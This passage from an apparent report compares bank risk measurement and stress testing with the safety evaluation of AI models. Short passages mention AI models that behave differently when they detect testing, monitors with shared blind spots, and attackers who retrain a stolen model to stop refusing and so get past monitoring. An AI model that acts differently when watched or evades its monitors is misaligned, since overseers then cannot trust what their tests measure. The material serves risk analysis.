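VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off, and a trader can exploit this. For example, a bet might earn $1 million each fortnight with a probability of 99.5% and otherwise lose $100 million. Its 99% VaR shows no loss, and the trader has an 88% chance of going a year without a loss. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is about $19 million.

VaR can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose a bank can make loans of 100 each, and every loan has an independent 4% chance of being lost entirely.

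| | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two loans of 100 to different borrowers | 100 | 103 |
| One loan of 200 to a single borrower | 0 | 160 |

Suppose a bank has 200 to lend, and each borrower has an independent 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. If the bank lends 100 to each of two borrowers, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so its 95% value-at-risk (VaR) is 100. If it lends all 200 to one borrower, the chance of a default is below 5%, so its VaR is 0. A bank trying to minimise VaR would therefore lend everything to one borrower, even though this raises the chance of losing all 200 from 0.16% to 4%.

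ES gives the sensible ranking. For a single loan, four-fifths of the worst 5% of cases lose 100 and the rest lose nothing, an average of 80. With two loans, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both default and another 4.84% in which exactly one does, so the average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5, or about 103. This is well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate figures. ES is subadditive, meaning that the risk it assigns to a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the risks it assigns to the parts. VaR is subadditive when results follow a bell curve but not in general, so a bank that gives each desk its own VaR limit cannot assume that its overall VaR will stay within the sum of those limits.

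### The move to expected shortfall

After the 2008 crisis the Basel Committee first added a second VaR, calculated from a period of stress, and then replaced both with a 97.5% ES. Switching from VaR to ES makes little difference by itself. Under a bell curve, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for the old 99% VaR. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table of daily losses, the ES is only 11% higher than the VaR. If LTCM had calculated ES from the same calm data with a bell curve, it would have got almost the same answer as it did with VaR.

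Other parts of the new rules address the errors of 1998 more directly. Banks must base ES on a stressed period, assume that hard-to-sell positions take up to 120 days to unload, and take less credit for correlations between different kinds of asset. But a bank still does not learn from these changes how many competitors hold the same trades.

Critics object that ES is harder to back-test. To check a VaR, a supervisor only has to count the days when losses exceeded it. To check an ES, the supervisor also has to judge whether the predicted average of the worst losses is right, and a year has only about six days in the worst 2.5%. One extreme day can dominate that average, so the test may misjudge the model. Basel's compromise is to set capital with ES but keep back-testing with VaR. This makes the checks more reliable, but they don't test the part of the tail that ES was meant to capture.

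Major jurisdictions have been slow to adopt the new trading rules, known as the FRTB. The EU brought in most of the latest Basel package in January 2025. But that June, the European Commission announced that it would delay the trading rules until 1 January 2027, according to Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028*. The UK has delayed its new requirements for internal models until 1 January 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026). Both were waiting to see what other countries would do. US regulators published a new set of Basel proposals on 19 March 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026).

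### The same errors in AI safety tests

AI developers also use past behaviour to predict rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without doing anything dangerous, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that allows up to 300 failures daily. Like VaR, a pass rate doesn't measure how bad the worst failures would be. The estimate also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests, which becomes less likely as users give the model more freedom. Safeguards may also fail together. Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous actions will both miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but close to 5% if they share a base model and the same blind spots. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. A developer that releases whichever version scores best on its safety tests repeats the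 mistake Jorion found at LTCM, because the winning version may owe part of its score to errors in the tests. A fresh set of tests, not used for training or for choosing between versions, would remove that bias but not the other problems.

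## What happens when banks measure their own risk?

A bank that uses its own risk model to set its capital gains from a low estimate, as an AI developer does when it rates the dangers of its own models. From 1998, banks could use value-at-risk (VaR) models to help set the capital for their trading positions. Most banks have far more money in loans than in trading positions. For loans, regulators first set capital using fixed percentages, then let large banks use their own estimates from 2007, and have since partly reversed that change.

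The first Basel accord, of 1988, sorted a bank's assets into broad groups and gave each group a risk weight, a percentage by which the bank multiplied the value of those assets. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of 0%, most home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%. The bank added up these risk-weighted assets and needed capital of 8% of the total. A bank with $100 of mortgages had risk-weighted assets of $50 and needed $4 of capital, while $100 of company loans required $8.

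Banks could exploit the groups because they were so broad. A loan to a struggling company at 9% interest needed no more capital than a loan to a solid one at 5%. Critics soon objected that this rewarded banks for picking the riskiest assets in each group (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). A bank could also sell its safest company loans, for which 8% capital was more than the risk justified, and keep the others. Its risk-weighted assets would then fall faster than its actual risk.

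### Letting banks do the measuring

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to fix this by tying capital to the risk of each loan. Behn and colleagues compare the idea to a pollution tax, since those who create more risk pay more. Banks knew their borrowers far better than any regulator did, and the Basel Committee hoped the prospect of lower requirements would encourage them to improve their risk management. To use its own model, a bank needed its supervisor's approval and had to show it had already relied on the model for at least three years. Other banks kept fixed weights.

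The bank does not choose its capital directly. It estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD) and, in the advanced version, the share of the loan it would then lose (LGD). For mortgages, it puts both into this formula, where K is the capital required per unit of lending:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and the Basel Committee fixes it at 0.15 for mortgages. The large expression containing Φ is the share of borrowers who default in a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse.

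Suppose 0.48% of the bank's mortgage borrowers default in an average year, and the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan after selling the house. The formula puts the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year at 6.5%, so the bank would lose 1.3 on every 100 of mortgages. It should already have allowed for the average loss of 0.1, so it needs capital of 1.2. This equals a risk weight of 15%, because 8% of 15 is 1.2.

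The model has reduced the bank's requirement from 4.0 to 1.2. That may be reasonable if the estimates are right, since well-secured mortgages often lose very little. But a bank holding only the minimum capital would now fail if its mortgages lost just 1.2% of their value. The requirement also falls by almost a fifth if the bank puts the default rate at 0.36% instead of 0.48%. A supervisor could hardly disprove the lower estimate from one year's results, because with 1,000 mortgages the bank would expect 3.6 defaults instead of 4.8, and chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about two.

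### The same loans, different answers

One way to test the models is to have several banks assess the same assets. In the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks ran their trading models on one invented portfolio of mostly simple positions. The highest and lowest results were far apart. About a quarter of the variation arose because supervisors had raised some banks' multipliers, and much of the rest came from a few modelling choices. In a second round, the Committee found that the differences were usually larger for more complex positions.

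The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks assessed the risk of lending to the same governments, companies and other banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. An outlier's estimates could move a 10% capital ratio to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range. The banks agreed most about companies and least about governments, which rarely default and so leave little data. The Committee also examined the actual portfolios of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what they owned, as the rules intended.

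Banks with little data will disagree about risk even if they model it honestly, so disagreement alone does not prove that they were gaming the rules. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared nine large US banks' estimates for loans they had in common. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the rest. It would be better evidence of gaming if banks made larger errors when they had more to gain.

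Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for this in US syndicated loans, which several banks make together. From 2010 to 2013, 15 banks reported default estimates for 14,870 such loans, and the researchers compared each estimate with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%. (Slides for a talk on *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a lower maximum of 20%.)

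The link between low capital and low risk estimates persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with its own average, so it probably doesn't arise just because some banks are always more optimistic and hold less capital. The link was stronger for large loans and for borrowers without public shares, whom outsiders find harder to assess. Banks with little capital also charged interest rates that were less closely related to their reported risk estimates, which suggests that they knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the figures they gave regulators.

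### Estimates that fell when they counted

Behn and colleagues could compare estimates of default probability that affected capital with estimates that did not, because German supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time over several years. Meanwhile, a bank used its model to set capital for some loans and fixed weights for others, but had to estimate default probabilities for both. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data adopted models, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

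Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, one that used its own estimate of default risk to set capital and one that did not yet do so. The banks whose estimates affected capital put the chance that a company would default within a year 22% to 29% lower than the other banks did for the same company, which reduced their capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. They charged similar or higher interest rates on these loans, so they seem to have charged for risk that they did not report. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, the capital requirement for all loans under the models would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

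The banks chose which portfolios to move first, which could have distorted the comparison, but they had to start with the models that worked best, so the estimates for those portfolios should have been more accurate. The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most capital, on loans to apparently safe companies and at banks that were short of capital. The underestimates were even larger under the advanced version of the rules, which let banks estimate more of the inputs.

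Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when their loans came under the new system. But by 2010, the models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks may have lent more to borrowers whose risk the model happened to underestimate, just as Long-Term Capital Management tended to pick trades whose risk its model underestimated. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

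The banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Some of this lending may have been useful, and Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh it against the lower capital. Regulators had also meant the models to save banks a little capital, as compensation for the cost of building the models, but not by underestimating defaults.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading, where losses quickly reveal a bad risk estimate. They used quarterly data from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk (VaR) estimate is correct, losses should exceed it on an average of 0.63 days a quarter. The actual average was 0.54, close to the expected figure, but the number of days varied widely.

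| Period | Days per quarter on which losses exceeded VaR |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Expected from a correct model | 0.63 |

The banks therefore tended to overstate their risk in calm years. But Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more days of excess losses in the next quarter, after controlling for shocks that hit all banks at once and for lasting differences between banks. Reported VaR also responded less to recent market swings at banks with little equity, which suggests that these banks were choosing convenient estimates of volatility.

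To check whether the models of weak banks had simply failed more often in the crisis, the researchers also looked at the fifth day of excess losses in a year, when penalties begin. A bank that reaches it is already under extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from reporting too little risk. Banks just past this point had almost five times as many days of excess losses in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Model quality is unlikely to drop so sharply between the fourth day and the fifth. Banks with little equity also underestimated their risk most when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

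### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A small London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. The press called one of the branch's traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his positions were big enough to move the market.

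The trouble began in late 2011, when JPMorgan's senior managers told the office to lower capital requirements by reducing its risk-weighted assets before new Basel rules arrived. The traders estimated that selling about a third of their portfolio would reduce those assets by $10 billion but cost around $500 million. To avoid that cost, they bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), the face value of the portfolio tripled in three months, from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

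In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limits. Its analysts argued that the bank's VaR model was too cautious, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one at the end of the month, while the office was still over the limit, according to a Senate report quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013). The new model halved the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). A formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the measured volatility about half as large as it should have been.

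Another of the bank's models estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, at 99% confidence. Its estimate jumped to $6.3 billion at the end of February, more than four times what it had been seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed this clear warning as "garbage". The bank could have avoided the very large trades of late March if it had acted on the estimate.

This figure was close to the final loss partly by coincidence. The model was estimating a loss that should occur about once in 100 years, not predicting the result for 2012. Credit markets were fairly calm that year, so even this model may have underestimated the danger. But it showed what the managers needed to know, which was that the risk had grown enormously.

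Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, concluded that capital rules strongly influence banks and that regulators should give banks less freedom over their models. The case supports both points. The traders worked hard to lower their risk-weighted assets, but did so by making the portfolio larger and more dangerous. By April 2013, JPMorgan had used at least four models for the same portfolio in 15 months, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

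### Paying someone else to do it

Regulators also relied on credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, to judge risk independently of the banks. But the company that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose business to a rival.

These incentives mattered most for securities backed by mortgages. An investment bank would buy thousands of home loans and sell investors rights to the repayments, divided into layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, so the agencies could give the top layer their highest rating, AAA, even if many of the loans were risky. From 2002, US rules gave AAA layers a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for the mortgages. A bank that sold $100 of mortgages and bought $100 of AAA securities made from similar loans could reduce its required capital from $4.00 to $1.60.

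A top layer is safer than the loans beneath it as long as defaults are scattered. If house prices fall across the country, many borrowers default together and the losses can reach the top. The rating agencies had given this risk too little weight. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Banks kept many of these securities on their balance sheets, partly because they had to hold so little capital against them.

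Even accurate ratings can lead banks to take more risk. Santos (2018) and co-authors compared loans with the same rating and found that those with higher interest rates were often the most likely to default when the whole economy was doing badly. A rating that measures only the average chance of default misses this, so a bank can earn more from these loans without holding more capital. Banks with less capital chose more of them. These loans are bad for the financial system because they lose money when other banks are also in trouble.

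After the crisis, US law required regulators to replace ratings in their capital rules (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Other countries still use ratings, but with more checks.

### The case for a simple rule

If banks' own estimates and paid ratings are both unreliable, regulators could ignore differences in risk between assets. A leverage ratio does this by dividing capital by total exposures, so a mortgage counts the same as a government bond of equal value.

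Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics if it runs so that the frisbee stays at a steady angle in its view. Haldane argued that bank regulators had instead relied on complex calculations. Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel III more than 600, and a large bank's models needed thousands or millions of estimates, many of them from short records. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, the ratio of capital to total assets before the crisis helped to predict which would fail, but the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets did not.

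That comparison should count against risk weights, but it does not show that a leverage ratio would work as well on its own. Many of those banks faced no leverage requirement before the crisis, so they had little reason to manipulate the ratio. Once the ratio is binding, Goodhart's law applies to it too, and a bank can, for example, shrink its balance sheet for the few days on which it has to report. The ratio would still be harder to manipulate than a default estimate, since an outsider can check total assets against the accounts. Behn and colleagues similarly argue that a crude rule can beat a refined one if the regulator cannot detect cheating on the refined one.

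More seriously, a flat ratio rewards banks for taking risks. Suppose a bank borrows at 3% and can buy either government bonds that pay 4% or company loans that pay 8% but lose 2% in an average year.

| For assets of 100 | Capital needed | Average profit | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds, 3% leverage ratio | 3 | 1.1 | 36% |
| Company loans, 3% leverage ratio | 3 | 3.1 | 103% |
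| Company loans, 100% risk weight | 8 | 3.2 | 41% |

With only a leverage ratio, the owners earn almost three times as much on the company loans as on the alternative. Adding a risk-weighted requirement makes the two almost equally attractive. The leverage ratio extends the flaw of Basel I's broad groups to the whole balance sheet, because it requires the same capital against every asset regardless of risk.

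### Two limits at once

Basel III therefore combines the approaches. A bank must meet its risk-weighted requirement and also a leverage ratio of at least 3%. In 2017 the Basel Committee added an output floor, which keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights, whatever its models estimate. The table shows the minimum capital for three banks that each have assets of 100, with an assumed internal weight of 50% for company loans. (It leaves out the extra buffers that banks need on top, and differences in which kinds of capital count.)

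| | Mortgages | Company loans | Government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights (50%, 100%, 0%) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Internal model (15%, 50%, 0%) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Output floor (72.5% of standard) | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Leverage ratio (3%) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Capital the bank needs** | **3.0** | **5.8** | **3.0** |

The mortgage bank would need capital of 1.2 under its own model. The output floor raises this to 2.9 and the leverage ratio raises it to 3.0, so the leverage ratio sets the bank's requirement. The output floor sets the requirement for the bank with company loans. Neither bank would reduce its required capital by lowering its default estimates further.

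Combining the leverage ratio with risk-weighted requirements does not remove the incentive to take risks. The bank with government bonds needs 3.0 in capital because of the leverage ratio, although its risk-weighted requirement is zero. It could replace about half of its bonds with company loans before it needed more capital. A higher leverage ratio protects better against bad models, but it also lets banks with safe assets add more risk without needing more capital. Regulators therefore have to use judgement in setting the ratio, and those in the US have recently changed theirs.

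### The rules in 2026

In 2014, the United States adopted a minimum leverage ratio of 5% for banking groups with more than $700 billion in assets, compared with the international minimum of 3%. Banks complained that it discouraged them from holding government bonds and from trading them when markets were under stress. In November 2025, regulators replaced the fixed extra 2 percentage points with half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, which is higher for banks whose failure would do more damage. Most of these groups now need a ratio of about 3.5% to 4.25%. The change reduced the parent companies' total capital requirement by less than 2%, because most of them already faced a stricter rule, but it reduced their banking subsidiaries' requirement by much more.

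Small US banks have an option close to Haldane's idea. They can ignore risk weights if their leverage ratio is above 9%, three times the international minimum. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* mentions that regulators have proposed lowering this threshold to 8%.

US regulators want to stop the largest banks from using internal models for loans. Their first proposal, in 2023, would have raised capital requirements by about 16%, and it met strong opposition. The new version, from March 2026, would remove internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Banks could still use models for trading. The new rules would be mandatory only for the eight US global systemically important banks and one other large institution.

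According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the 2023 US plan would have made large banks calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways, with a 72.5% floor under the remaining internal models. The 2026 version requires only one calculation. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that the new version also omits the international floor for trading risk, and that other countries may respond by loosening their own rules.

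Regulators can set standard weights low, so using them does not guarantee that banks hold more capital. The proposal would cut the weight for many loans to financially sound companies from 100% to 65%, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*. At an 8% requirement, a bank would need $5.20 of capital for every $100 of these loans, instead of $8. Real Estate Roundtable's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) puts the overall reduction in capital requirements for the largest banks at 2.4%. Two companion proposals would change the surcharge on systemically important banks and lower some weights for smaller banks. According to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), the aim is to increase lending. The regulators argue that capital would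 stay far above its level before the 2008 crisis, and they gave the public until 18 June 2026 to comment.

Europe is letting banks keep internal models for loans but limiting how far the models can lower capital requirements. The EU's output floor began at 50% in 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, and the UK plans to introduce its own from January 2027. European banks will still have a reason to improve their estimates, and some reason to understate risk. The US proposal would remove both incentives for loans and rely on regulators to choose weights that match the risk.

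## How do firms search for what would break them?

Many of the banks that reported low risk before 2008 also ran stress tests that assumed mild shocks. In a stress test, a firm estimates what it would lose if particular events happened. It does not need to know how likely the events are, but someone has to choose them.

Suppose a home insurer owns $500 million of bonds. A sensitivity test changes one number at a time, and might show that an 8% fall in bond prices would cost the insurer $40 million. A scenario test estimates the combined effect of connected events, such as a recession in which bond prices fall, customers cancel their policies and fraudulent claims rise. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) defines a reverse stress test as taking a bad outcome, such as insolvency or running out of cash, and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. Unlike the other two tests, it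 can't conclude that the firm survives, because it assumes from the start that the firm has failed.

### Why mild tests were not enough

The FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, proposed reverse stress tests in December 2008, the year after a run on the British bank Northern Rock. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, it complained that firms assumed market trouble would be brief and that most had not seriously questioned their business models.

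Recent history made mild stress tests look reasonable. UK banks had to simulate a 1-in-25-year shock. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) points out that the worst fall in UK output in the 25 years to 2007 was 1.4%, but the average 1-in-25-year fall in records going back to 1857 was 3.8%.

Incentives also discouraged severe stress tests. Before the crisis, officials asked a group of bankers why their tests were so mild. One replied that nobody had a reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. When the authorities later gave banks a common scenario to run, some said it would take months. Haldane concluded that the banks were using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks, and called the practice "regulatory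 camouflage".

From December 2010, UK banks and insurers had to find circumstances that would make their business plans unviable, assess how likely these were, and act if the risk was unacceptably high. Under the 2012 version of the rule (*Reverse stress testing* in the PRA Rulebook), a firm fails when the market loses confidence in it, which may happen well before it runs out of money. The board or senior managers had to approve the reverse stress test at least once a year.

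In *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), the FSA promised not to turn the results of reverse stress tests directly into higher capital requirements. This gave firms less reason to hide bad scenarios, but it also weakened their incentive to take the exercise seriously.

British actuaries objected to including insurers in reverse stress testing. In The Actuarial Profession's *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), they pointed out that many insurers had closed to new business and still dealt normally with their reinsurers. This is a fair point about insurers that close in good order, but a reverse stress test can reveal which insurers would be unable to do so.

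### Breaking an invented insurer

Suppose the home insurer has $200 million in capital. Its managers first define failure as capital falling below $80 million. They judge that below that level, the insurer's credit rating would drop so far that mortgage lenders would stop accepting its policies, and its customers would leave even though it was still solvent. The insurer can therefore lose up to $120 million without failing.

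The managers then list possible causes, including a hurricane, a reinsurer that cannot pay, a fall in bond prices, a large fraud, and the collapse of the company that runs the claims software. The FSA told firms to look three to five years ahead and to consider sudden and slow failures. It also accepted scenarios in which a firm is too cautious and loses out to competitors.

In this example, a bad hurricane produces claims of $300 million. The insurer pays the first $50 million and its reinsurers owe the other $250 million. One reinsurer owes a fifth of that, so if it defaulted, the insurer would have to pay another $50 million.

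| Events | Loss ($ million) | Capital left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 50 | 150 |
| Bond prices fall by 8% | 40 | 160 |
| Hurricane and fall in bond prices | 90 | 110 |
| Hurricane and reinsurer's default | 100 | 100 |
| **All three** | **140** | **60** |

Only all three events together end the business, so the managers must judge whether that combination is plausible. Suppose the annual chance is 2% for the hurricane, 10% for the fall in bond prices and 0.5% for the reinsurer's default. If the events are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 years on average. But a reinsurer that has lost money on its own bonds, and owes hurricane claims to insurers all along the coast, is much more likely to default. If its chance of default in such a year is 25%, the combination happens once in 2,000 years.

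The FSA did not require such figures, and let firms rank their scenarios by likelihood instead. The 25% is a guess, but the managers have still learned that their protection is most likely to fail when they need it.

An insurer could meet the 1-in-200 standard and still ignore this scenario, but the remedy may be cheap. If no reinsurer covers more than a tenth of the claims, one default costs $25 million instead of $50 million, and the insurer ends with $85 million. If two reinsurers default together, the insurer is back at $60 million. The managers should check whether their reinsurers all depend on the same companies for their own cover. They could also demand collateral to keep if a reinsurer does not pay.

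### The board's own assessment

Solvency II also requires a broader exercise, the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Under Article 45, set out in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, every insurer must assess how much capital it needs for its own risks and strategy, whether it continuously meets the legal requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind those requirements.

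The standard formula leaves some risks out. For example, it requires no capital against the chance that an EU government will default on bonds in its own currency, so an insurer with a lot of one country's debt has to consider that risk itself. According to EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), the board should steer the insurer's assessment of its own risks, challenge the results, and know about all material risks, including those that nobody can quantify.

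The board also has to look beyond the next year. Suppose an insurer has capital of 150, is required to hold 100, and plans to grow by 20% a year. If the requirement grows at the same rate, the insurer will need 173 after three years, but if it keeps profits of 5 a year, it will have only 165. The board can see this gap in time to raise capital, buy more reinsurance or grow more slowly.

The United States introduced its version after the insurance group AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of losses in a non-insurance unit in London. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), puts the number of reports at about 300 a year. The rules cover insurers with more than $500 million in annual premiums and groups with more than $1 billion.

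Regulators use the assessment reports to decide how closely to examine an insurer, according to a draft of NAIC's revised manual (NAIC, 2025). The assessment does not set the insurer's capital requirement. Regulators do not prescribe standard stresses, because each insurer has different risks, but they may comment on the stresses an insurer chooses.

It is hard to know how often these assessments change a board's decisions, partly because the US reports are confidential. When industry groups worried that the work would overburden small and medium-sized insurers, EIOPA replied that a proper assessment would improve how these insurers were run and that they should not treat it as a compliance exercise. In the United States, an update expected in December 2026 would clarify that insurers should show how much each main risk adds to their capital needs, now and over the planning period. Regulators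 have received these reports since 2015 and still need to ask for this, which suggests that many reports have been less useful than they hoped.

### When supervisors choose the disaster

Supervisors can stop firms from choosing mild scenarios by setting the scenario themselves. In early 2009, when investors did not trust US banks' accounts, regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession. In May they published each group's projected losses, which totaled about $600 billion over two years. Ten groups together needed $75 billion in new capital, and the Treasury had promised to provide what they could not raise from investors. Most raised it privately, and confidence in the banks recovered.

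The scenario was not especially harsh, since actual unemployment in 2009 was higher than in the scenario. The test probably worked because investors could check the detailed results against their own estimates and knew that the government would fill any gap.

Europe had no common fund to do this, so a harsh result could have started a panic. In July 2010, only seven of 91 banks failed a Europe-wide test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, which left out most of their holdings. The FSA warned that the results were not forecasts, partly because the test assumed that banks' balance sheets would stay the same.

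The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the next test, in July 2011. That test measured only capital, and three months later Dexia needed a rescue because it could no longer renew its short-term borrowing. A reverse stress test that began with lenders refusing to lend would have been more likely to find this weakness.

In the United States, stress test results now help set large banks' capital requirements. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results over two years and publishing its models and scenarios for comment in advance. These changes would make requirements more predictable and let outsiders find mistakes. But banks could use the published models to pick assets whose risk the models underestimate. The Bank of England has run its main test of bank capital every other year since 2025, instead of annually.

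### Working back from an AI disaster

An AI developer could also run a reverse stress test, but it would need a different definition of failure. A test of its business plan might show that a price war could bankrupt the company, but miss a disaster that harms only people outside it. A government or regulator could instead choose the outcomes that developers must work back from.

Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, review several engineering methods that could help. In one, fault tree analysis, the analyst puts the disaster at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes, noting at each step whether all the causes must occur or any one is enough.

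Suppose the disaster is a two-week regional blackout caused by attackers using an AI model. If they use the developer's own service, they must get past its identity checks (a 20% chance of success), the model's training to refuse such requests (10%), the developer's monitoring (5%) and the grid's defences (10%). If these safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

Working back from the blackout, the analyst would also ask how else attackers could use the model. With a stolen copy, they could avoid the identity checks and monitoring, and could train the model to stop refusing. Only the grid's defences would remain. If 2% of attackers had a stolen copy, about one attempt in 480 would succeed, 21 times as many as if none had one.

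These probabilities are invented, but the tree is useful without them. The route through the developer's service requires four safeguards to fail, while the route through theft requires only two failures, in the developer's security and in the grid's defences. Engineers call a set of failures a minimal cut set if together they are enough to cause the disaster but no smaller part of the set is. The sets with the fewest failures are a good place to look for weaknesses. A developer that only tested how well its model refuses harmful requests would never find the route through theft.

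A fault tree can still underestimate the risk if the safeguards share a weakness, as an AI model and a monitor built from that model may. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI risk estimates often leave out such dependencies. They suggest Bayesian networks, in which the chance of one failure can depend on whether another has happened. Another method they review, STPA, can identify possible accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously.

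Developers' frameworks mostly work forward from a capability threshold to the safeguards it calls for. Meta's framework of February 2025 was an exception, because it started with catastrophic outcomes and mapped the routes to them. The EU's code of practice also asks for risk scenarios, but the tiers developers use to decide which risks are acceptable must be based on capabilities. Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. AI Frontiers warns that developers who start with the technology may underestimate a risk by ignoring attackers' motives, or overestimate it by ignoring the obstacles attackers would meet in society.

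Working forward from tests of a new model, however, may reveal an ability that nobody had connected to a disaster, whereas a backward search covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to list. Developers therefore need both methods. They also need outside help, because they know little about a power grid's defences, whereas an insurer can read its own reinsurance contracts.

The timing of each safeguard also matters. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and later repair cannot substitute for prevention if no review can catch an irreversible action before it happens. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and some reviews do catch actions in time. But it suggests that developers should mark the last point on each route at which someone could still stop the disaster, and not count safeguards that act later, such as closing attackers' accounts after they have stolen the model.

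A fault tree could easily become a formality if the developer were free to release the model regardless of the results. A regulator could require, for example, that at least two safeguards block every route to a listed disaster before release. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They caution that such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI models because even the developers do not fully understand how the models work.

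Regulators could also learn from comparing developers. The FSA said it might look across firms' reverse stress tests for common causes of failure, such as a supplier that many of them used. An AI regulator with fault trees from several developers might find that the developers all rely on the same cloud provider or monitoring software, which none of them could discover from its own tree.

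## How did risk move outside the rules before 2008?

Capital requirements and stress tests apply only to firms and activities inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what a set of rules covers. Before 2008, a great deal of lending took place outside it, in what economists call shadow banking.

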